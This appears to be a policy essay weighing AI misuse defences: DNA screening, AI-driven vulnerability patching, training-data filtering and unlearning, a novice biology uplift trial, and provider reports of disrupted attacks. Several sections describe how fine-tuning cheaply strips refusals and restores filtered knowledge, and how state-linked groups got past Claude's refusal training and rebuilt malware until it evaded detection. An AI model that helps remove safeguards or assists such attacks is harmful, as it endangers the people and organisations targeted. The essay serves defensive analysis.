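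Screening also covers only part of the threat. It can't catch someone who starts from a natural sample or makes DNA on their own machine. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore add other measures: tracking access to dangerous materials, using AI to judge which new compounds are riskiest, and asking trusted experts to try to get past the controls. It is very hard to tell how well such measures work against a rare and enormous harm. Unlike a bank, which learns from thousands of frauds a day which of its checks fail, a DNA supplier has almost no real attacks to learn from.

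### Finding and fixing software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it privately to the maintainers, who confirm it, then write and release a fix, called a patch. Attackers can exploit the flaw on a user's computer until that user installs the patch. After that, no attacker can, however skilled he is and whichever model he has, and lawful users lose no function they wanted. A patch therefore stops almost every attack on its flaw with hardly any false alarms, but it covers only that flaw.

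In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. After a month the organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. The programme added about 150 organisations in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026).

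Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the clearest success. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla considered high-severity. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version. Mozilla pays engineers to maintain Firefox, and because browsers usually update themselves, the fixes reach most users soon after release.

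Much other software depends on open-source code that volunteers maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and its dashboard of the results (Anthropic, 2026) shows how many flaws drop out at each stage. The May figures here come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
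| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%. But over the same period maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three, so the number of reported, unfixed flaws tripled to almost 4,500. Anthropic said in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that had been patched, and most had not.

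Even the number of fixes is disputed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public list of individual flaws. The list marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September, while the dashboard had gained 208 fixes over the same period. Anthropic may be slow to update the list, but it has not reconciled the numbers. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had already objected, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that the company was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. By either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

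Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But secrecy and fast patching may have kept attackers from using the flaws that mattered, and the figure is consistent with either explanation.

### How serious is a flaw?

A long list of flaws is less useful to defenders if they don't know which to fix first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

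One disagreement concerned Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in it critical because an attacker could control other customers' tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal password. Nobody can tell that from the source code, since it depends on how people install and run the program. The model lacked the deployment context, as a model that writes emails does, but here the mistake wastes a maintainer's time instead of helping a criminal.

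Maintainers also have to deal with false reports of flaws. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings straight to maintainers who ask for them. Of 34 published reports from the service, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and left nine open. Outside firms confirmed 94% of reviewed flaws, but these were probably the best candidates, so they may not represent the rest.

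Developers can also limit the code that strangers can reach, which avoids writing a patch for every flaw. Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 open-source projects, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, responded with a version in which users who haven't logged in can no longer reach about 20% of the code. This protects against unknown flaws in that code as well as known ones.

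### Patches that arrive too late

Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

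Organisations are much slower. They test a patch before installing it because it can break something else, and testing commonly takes two to six weeks even for ordinary software. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company Tuskira that three to five months pass between a private report and an installed fix. The estimate is rough and based on typical delays, and Tuskira sells help with this problem.

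For serious flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Once a patch exists, it will wait 30 days before releasing full technical details, so if maintainers patch a flaw in two weeks, the details will come out after about six weeks. By Tuskira's estimate, a typical company would remain exposed for seven to fifteen weeks after that.

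Anthropic's reason for the shorter deadline is that if one model can find a flaw, another soon will, so a long deadline may only give attackers time to find it too. The public list marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September, which is consistent with this. Anthropic will agree to longer timetables for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. Whether the shorter deadline helps overall depends on how many organisations speed up because of it, and the slowest may be unable to.

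### Defenders need capable models too

Glasswing would have been impossible with a model that couldn't find flaws or refused to. Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that defenders lose more than attackers when developers make models useless for security work, and the student defenders whose requests models refused are a small example. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) take this further in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They think most organisations have been protected, without knowing it, by a shortage of skilled attackers, and that AI removes this protection.

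An attack is profitable when the chance of success times the expected payoff exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance of extorting $20,000 from a small school, so an attempt is worth $200 on average. A skilled person's time costs more than that, so he leaves the school alone. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $20, he can profit by attacking every small school in the country, even though most attempts will fail.

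Zhuo and colleagues conclude that filters and refusals won't stop attackers, who can retrain an open-weight model. They argue that defenders therefore need agents that can attack the defenders' own systems and find the weak points first. They would keep these agents inside audited test environments and use what the agents learn to train others that can only defend. Their proposal needs strict control over who holds a dangerous model, at least for a time.

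Glasswing rests on the same assumption. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months and wanted defenders to fix flaws before then. The benefit of restricting the model depends on how many flaws they fix in that time, and the November figures for open-source software are discouraging. Companies that repair their own code have done better. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for companies, patched over 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model. The people doing this work were paid for it and didn't need anyone else's agreement.

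### Hospitals, schools and water companies

Large technology firms can hire people to install patches, but a small hospital may have a scanner whose maker stopped issuing updates years ago and only one person looking after its computers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such organisations are at real risk, and they call OpenAI's cybersecurity grants and Glasswing important but insufficient.

In 2026, 116 organisations signed an open letter calling for stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks, especially for hospitals and critical infrastructure. No hospital or water utility signed it, as Wolfgang Goerlich points out in IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). He attributes the risk to under-resourced teams, old systems and missing patches, "problems that will take more than model access and subsidized tokens". A model that finds more flaws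 in a hospital's network is of little use if the hospital can't fix the ones it already knows about.

Bain & Company, a consultancy, says that much of the equipment in energy, water and manufacturing is decades old and can't be patched effectively. It thinks many companies will need to spend up to twice as much on security, or more, while most plan increases of about 10% a year. That gap is large, though Bain advises companies on such spending, so its estimate may be high.

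Defenders of the downstream approach reply that patching isn't the only option. A hospital can divide its network so that an attacker who breaks into the reception computer can't reach the scanners, and it can limit what each account may do. Josh More, also at IANS, thinks such unglamorous measures work better than learning another security product. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory would redesign infrastructure so that no digital attack can cause the worst failures. For example, a water company might fit a mechanical valve that limits the pressure whatever command the control computer sends, which would work even if the attack used a flaw nobody had found yet.

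These replies show that slow patching needn't be fatal. But a redesign takes years and money, and attackers' tools improve every few months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that large companies, ideally brought together by the government, help secure small businesses, open-source projects and utilities, and supply some of the tools. Until this happens on a large scale, restrictions on the most capable hacking models protect the organisations that need such help more than they protect Cloudflare or Mozilla.

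### Who pays for the defence?

Open-source maintainers bear some of the burden that Narayanan and Kapoor concede falls on the rest of society. Several told Anthropic in May that they had no capacity left, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. OSS Scanner shifts some of the checking that Anthropic's contractors used to do onto volunteers like Stenberg, although they have to opt in. Anthropic offers free scans, six months of free access to Claude for eligible maintainers and, where possible, a suggested patch with each report.

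Kapoor and Narayanan think one advantage of strengthening society's defences is that it doesn't impose costs on AI companies. A hospital that has to double its security budget may see that as the main problem with the idea. Sparing developers these costs helps keep AI cheap and widely available, but a developer that pays nothing for the harm it enables has less reason to limit it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* mentions the principle of the least cost avoider, from the economic analysis of law, which assigns responsibility for preventing a harm to whoever can do so most cheaply. For a fraudulent transfer this is often the bank. For a dangerous DNA order it is the supplier, and for a flaw in curl it is Stenberg and his colleagues, who know the code. But those who can fix a problem most cheaply can't always afford to, and don't always profit from the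 technology that made it urgent. Maintainers could do the repairs while AI companies and the large firms that use the code pay for them.

Software companies have accepted such costs before. According to Lawfare, customers and policymakers pushed Microsoft into stopping feature work on Windows, and 8,500 employees spent two months learning to write secure software. But Microsoft was repairing its own product. Anthropic didn't write curl, and an AI developer can argue that the flaws existed before its model found them. That argument is weaker for frauds and attacks that would not have happened without the model.

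Failed defences also cost money. According to CSIS, the credit company Equifax had to spend at least $1 billion on court-ordered security improvements after its data breach, on top of legal settlements. By then, hackers had already taken the data of people who never chose to deal with the company.

### Harms with nowhere to intercept them

Defences outside the model have little chance to stop some kinds of misuse. Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate on his own laptop and sends it through an encrypted app needs no bank, supplier or public platform. The victim may be the first person able to raise an alarm, and by then others have seen the picture. A company that sells such images as a service needs a payment processor and perhaps an app store, which can cut it off, but neither can stop people from running free models on their own laptops.

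Propaganda made from accurate news stories passes through social media platforms, but so do millions of honest posts. A platform that removes every caption it suspects of being slanted will silence lawful users, as an overcautious model does.

Downstream defences also come too late to stop an attack with an engineered pathogen that is already spreading, though vaccines and ventilation can reduce the deaths. There are few good places to stop the attacker after the DNA order, so stopping them at that point is especially important. For the same reason, it is more valuable for a model to refuse to help, or to lack the capability, at an earlier step.

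## Is dangerous capability a property of the model itself?

A model that refuses to explain how to make a virus more transmissible may still have the explanation in its weights. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the explanation, which remains after they remove the refusal. People who want safety built into the model base their argument on this fact.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Cullen O'Keefe co-wrote a year before he replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives three reasons for regulating the most capable models directly. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the capabilities can spread to people the developer never approved. The paper's first example is a model that lets a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons.

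Safety engineers such as McDermid and colleagues would answer that a capability is dangerous only when it is used in a particular application. But the developer of an open-weight model can't control how it is used after release. Suppose five million people download it and one in a million would release a pathogen if they could. All but five deployments are harmless. Five more swindlers would hardly change the amount of fraud worldwide, but one person with a pathogen could start a pandemic. The model's capabilities are therefore the only part of this risk that the developer can control.

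### Why refusals come off

Anyone who holds a model's weights can continue its training, which is called fine-tuning. An attacker can collect examples of a model complying with harmful requests and adjust the weights in small steps until this model complies too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that such attacks had consistently undone existing safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode the safeguards by accident, for example when a company trains a model on its own documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) points out that whoever runs the weights can simply remove a provider's filters.

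Refusal training is fragile because it mostly leaves the underlying knowledge intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes it as often being a "wrapper" over capabilities that are still there. A post on *Deep Ignorance* by EleutherAI, the non-profit lab that led the study, concludes that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where people use a model through interfaces that its developer monitors.

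A model's refusals and capabilities are both encoded in its weights, but an attacker can remove the refusals in an afternoon. Adding a capability the model never had should take longer, and researchers have begun to measure how much longer.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, trained several versions of one language model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version learned from unfiltered text. To filter the text for the others, the researchers had another model extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version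 used a small classifier during the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list of terms had flagged. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. One question asks which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores did not measurably drop on everyday reasoning or on 53 school and university subjects outside biology.

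Anthropic tried the same approach and reported a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) reports that removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data cut the model's accuracy on harmful questions by 33% relative to guessing. For example, a model that scored 55% where guessing scores 25% would lose a third of its 30-point advantage and score 45%. It would know less about weapons but would still know a good deal.

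Developers already filter the training data of released models, though outsiders can't judge how well. OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model mentions filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also criticizes model cards, the documents that accompany a release, for often omitting how much data the developer removed.

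Filtering out whole documents is crude because an article about genetically modified sweet potatoes may contain one sentence on hepatitis B, and the filter must either drop the article or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier to mark individual tokens and hid only those. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse in biology, and about the same in other subjects.

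Their experiment also counters the old worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse it. After refusal training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. A model trained on data with whole documents filtered out did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Unlearning after training

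Filtering means training a new model, which is expensive. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from a finished one. In representation misdirection, a common method, the developer trains the model a little further so that its internal signals on a forbidden topic move towards random noise while its signals on other topics stay the same. Circuit breaking similarly pushes the signals for harmful material away from their usual pattern.

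Unlearning looks as good as filtering when models are tested only with questions. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking beat filtering on multiple-choice questions but lost to it in the harder format. But fine-tuning quickly restores the unlearned knowledge. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (April 2025) wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal but had "so far remained elusive technically". They also feared that it would damage too many beneficial uses.

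*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that intervenes during training. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text that a classifier has labelled as belonging to that subject can change only the reserved part, which the researchers set to zero after training. The method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does, because what the model learns from unlabelled text on the subject also tends to end up in the reserved part. Such errors are a serious problem for filters. When the classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. The new method needs about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

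*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression. It filters out medical documents, and after every 50 ordinary training steps it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them.

### How much training brings the knowledge back

All these groups then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. In the table, "restored" means that the model matched one trained on all the data. The first row instead gives how long the model resisted the fine-tuning.

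| Study | What was missing, and from what size of model | Fine-tuning that restored it | Fine-tuning that undid unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on biological threats, 6.9 billion parameters | Resisted up to 305 million tokens | Less than a tenth as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, 254 million | 85 to 92 million tokens for filtering, 92 million for the reserved part | 13 million tokens |
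| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine, 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens for filtering, 2.1 million with suppression | 0.15 million tokens, on top of filtering |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins, 3 billion | 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip | Not tested |

The rows differ in subject, model size and measure of success, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Within rows, keeping knowledge out of a model usually lasts longer than removing it afterwards, and suppressing it during training lasts longer still. Even so, undoing these protections takes few tokens. Glarou and Jaggi multiplied the attacker's work by 20, but only to 2.1 million tokens, roughly the length of 15 or 20 novels. They also tried Rathi and Radford's token-level filtering at the same scale, and about 230,000 tokens undid it. The factor of 7,000 therefore measures how little medicine the model learned in its original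 training, not how hard an attacker would have to work.

Running 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is cheaper than it sounds. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Security Institute, estimate that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

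They expect the data to be the harder part. Making the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover only a harmless proxy, cost over $200,000. A collection on actual weapons would need experts willing to write it. If this is right, anyone who filters a model's training data should guard the discarded documents, because they could easily be used to undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private.

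The argument about data fails for protein models. These learn from amino acid sequences, much as language models learn from text, and biologists use them to design molecules and predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually release the weights. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models from their definition of frontier AI because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better, but such models may help people design new pathogens. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences, which come from a standard scientific database. Restoring the missing capability cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

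The filter also worked unevenly across virus families. The 3-billion-parameter model became clearly worse at predicting mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly changed on the family that includes influenza. A developer who reported only the average would give a false sense of security about flu.

Maiwald et al. and Rathi and Radford both found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models is bigger in larger models, and for proteins the gap also became harder to close as models grew. Both trends favour filtering, but nobody has published such measurements for models anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

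### Documents supplied at the time of use

An attacker can also put the information in the prompt instead of changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts how the model processes the topic, even when the information is in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, but fine-tuning combined with the abstracts defeated every defence tested.

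O'Brien and colleagues play this problem down, arguing that a person who can search for a paper can also read it. That is fair for a small model that repeats an abstract. A much stronger model could explain the paper to a beginner, compare it with ten others and notice an error in the method, and much of its value to an attacker would come from these abilities. A model may also assemble a forbidden skill from permitted pieces, a related problem that *Position* lists as unsolved.

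A company that keeps its weights private could train a model without the dangerous material and attach a library of that material for trusted users only. In an open model, the same ability to supply the missing material weakens the defence of leaving it out of training.

### What lawful users lose

Removing a specialised subject from a model barely changes its scores on general tests, but specialists would notice the loss. A vaccine developer needs much of the virology that a filter removes, and in every study that targeted medical knowledge for removal, performance fell more in biology than in other subjects. Unlike refusing a single request, removing the knowledge leaves the model unable to answer anyone's questions on the subject.

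Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) offer a way round this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add extra neurons to the network in groups, one for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology group learns from it, and the rest of the network stays frozen. A provider could switch that group on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else, or delete it before publishing the weights. Anthropic, which took part in the work, calls the groups removable compartments. If this worked at full scale, a company could sell one model to both the public and specialists, and jailbreaks couldn't give the public the specialists' capabilities. In the Alignment Forum version of the paper, the researchers acknowledge a weakness. With the groups switched off, bigger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, because general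 intelligence makes up for some missing facts.

Filtering is also poorly suited to limiting hacking skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit attack skills, which are closely intertwined with defensive ones.

Removing bad examples from the training data does not reliably make a model behave well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because facts about a virus come from a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without special knowledge.

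### Whether the knowledge helps a novice

All these methods assume that knowledge in the weights would help someone do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted this for pathogens because the hard parts are practical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the web without AI and 77 to use the web along with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core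 tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. So few finished that the result is weak evidence about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

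The researchers afterwards pooled the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that novices with AI would succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as novices without it. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range. If 10% of novices managed a task with the web alone, about 14% would be expected to manage it with AI, but anything from 7% to 26% would be plausible. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, is well inside the interval. Under the model, the chance of some benefit was about 85%, and a threefold gain was unlikely.

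The detailed results suggest that AI helped modestly. Of the participants with AI, 69% learned to keep cells alive, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through most of the individual steps. For assembling DNA, however, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and beginners couldn't tell that they were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. The result for cells fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that cell growth is one of the hard parts, since more than half of the novices managed it with the web alone. The results better support their general point about practical difficulty.

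The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack, because participants had a stocked laboratory and did the steps as separate exercises. But in one respect it probably understates the danger today, because most participants' AI help came from models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Anthropic alone has since released several generations of stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with a model from 2026.

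### Anthropic's two thresholds

The newer evidence comes from Anthropic's assessment of its own models, which uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and Anthropic treats its strongest models of 2026 as having reached it. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do even more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

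Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved in the lab with older models. Anthropic made a cautious judgement about much better models, partly about people who already have money and skill. The trial's results and Anthropic's judgement can both be right. The trial is weak evidence against CB-1 for current models, because it tested models a year older and its uncertainty interval allows for a large effect. Anthropic's judgement is stronger evidence of the models' knowledge than of what a beginner would do with them.

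The comparison also shows that "the model's uplift" is a slightly misleading phrase, because uplift depends on who is using the model. An expert can spot a wrong DNA sequence and ask again, while a beginner orders the wrong materials. The same model may therefore be nearly useless to a beginner but dangerous in an expert's hands. A developer who lets anyone download a model has to plan for expert users.

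### The software around the weights

Even with no person involved, what a system can do depends on the model's harness as well as its weights. The harness is the software that determines which text the model receives, what it can store and which tools it can use. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results on a test made up of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context over a long task.

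The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. For someone worried about misuse, the higher score matters more, because an attacker will use whatever software works best. An evaluator who tested only with the standard harness would have concluded that the model fails more than a third of the test. Arguments from inability therefore hold only for the harnesses that somebody has tried. ARC-AGI-3 has nothing to do with weapons, so we can't assume the gap would be the same size in biology. But a model that loses track of a long laboratory plan might also do better with good memory software.

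Capability depends partly on deployment, which supports the contextual view. This is also a reason for more caution about releasing weights, because anyone can write a harness and people keep improving harnesses after a model's release. A developer who publishes weights gives others both the model's current capabilities and any that better harnesses will add later.

### How far open-weight models trail

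How long a developer can withhold a capability depends on when others offer it freely. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. By May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at four months, in an analysis cited by *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models refuse dangerous biology requests. Kapoor and Narayanan give a similar estimate.

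A lag in general ability is only a rough guide to a lag in dangerous knowledge. An open-model developer that filters its training data could stay further behind in virology than in mathematics, while one that trains heavily on biology papers could be ahead. If the four-month lag applies, a company that removes a capability from its closed model, or refuses to provide it, delays attackers by about that long. If Tuskira's estimate of patching times is right, that is enough time for roughly one round of software patches. DNA suppliers could also update their screening software in that time, but building up vaccine stocks or improving ventilation in public buildings would take far longer.

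Holding a capability back for longer would require developers of open-weight models to hold it back too, and data filtering, unlearning and the reserved parts of a network are most of the methods they have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for shared data filters and for unlearning that survives retraining, and lists them alongside worldwide screening of DNA orders. On present evidence, a filter would stop people who have no dataset or don't know how to fine-tune a model, who may be most of those who would try, but it would not stop a competent group with the right documents and $100. If someone later publishes those documents, nobody can recall the copies of the model already on people's computers.

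## Do refusals and other safeguards reduce misuse in practice?

A safeguard reduces misuse if it leads to fewer or weaker attacks. Counting refusals doesn't measure this, because someone the model refuses may give up, reword the request, try another company's chatbot, or use a script they already have. The fraction of harm that a refusal averts, r in the rule for refusing, depends on how many people do each of these things.

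Researchers can't run the experiment that would show most clearly whether safeguards reduce misuse. It would give some would-be criminals a model with safeguards and others a model without them, then compare how many people each group harmed. Instead, researchers rely on the misuse that providers notice, what criminals write to each other, and what testers can get a model to do.

Providers see only their own users. If Anthropic bans a hacker and he moves to an open-weight model on his own computer, Anthropic's records show one fewer attacker even though he is still attacking people. Failures are also easier to see than successes. When a safeguard fails, there is a victim and an account to investigate, but when someone gives up after one refusal, the only trace is a refused request that looks much like one from a curious student. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Hughes, Collier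 and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, warn that security companies' reports are far from objective, because these companies gain from presenting a small experiment as a major trend.

### What providers see

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which the company believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had built a system around Claude Code to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

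Human operators chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, and Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

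Claude's refusal training failed here, since the attackers got past it and the model did most of their work. Account monitoring did better, though it caught the group only after some of the break-ins. Monitoring also let Anthropic warn the victims, which a refusal can't do. Claude's mistakes held the attackers back too, because it sometimes reported passwords it had made up or presented public information as a secret it had extracted.

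Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, so it can't tell whether the attackers stopped after the bans or carried on with another model.

*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It reports that 67.3% of them had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share that the company's scoring system rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

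Anthropic interprets the rise as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous, and it may be right. But the same rise would appear if Anthropic got better at spotting serious attackers, or if casual attackers stopped using Claude while serious ones stayed. Selection also matters because the company included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many attackers Anthropic missed and how many never used Claude, which can't be learned from a list of banned accounts.

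Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most recent cases, from operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. One group, whose methods and targets it considers consistent with Russian state espionage, used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Antivirus software that looks for known malware is much less effective when attackers can keep changing their malware automatically, so a provider that bans such a group also helps protect a defence outside its own service.

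Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, got around account controls by stealing one victim's key to an AI service. They used it for about three weeks to attack others. Verifying the account holder's identity would not have helped, because the holder was a lawful business.

These reports contain one rough comparison between safeguards of different strength. The hackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable, which has stricter filters, or on the Mythos models, which only vetted partners can use. This is what we would expect if the filters and vetting worked, but Fable was public for only about two months of the period. Part of the reason is that the US government restricted it within days of its June launch, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI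 Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports. Attackers may also have found the cheaper models good enough. If the filters did push attackers towards Opus, the attackers lost some capability but still carried out the attacks Anthropic describes.

The cases show that skilled and persistent groups get past Anthropic's safeguards, even though the company invests heavily in them. Anthropic says these cases are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse, so they don't indicate how common such attacks are.

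### What criminals say about AI

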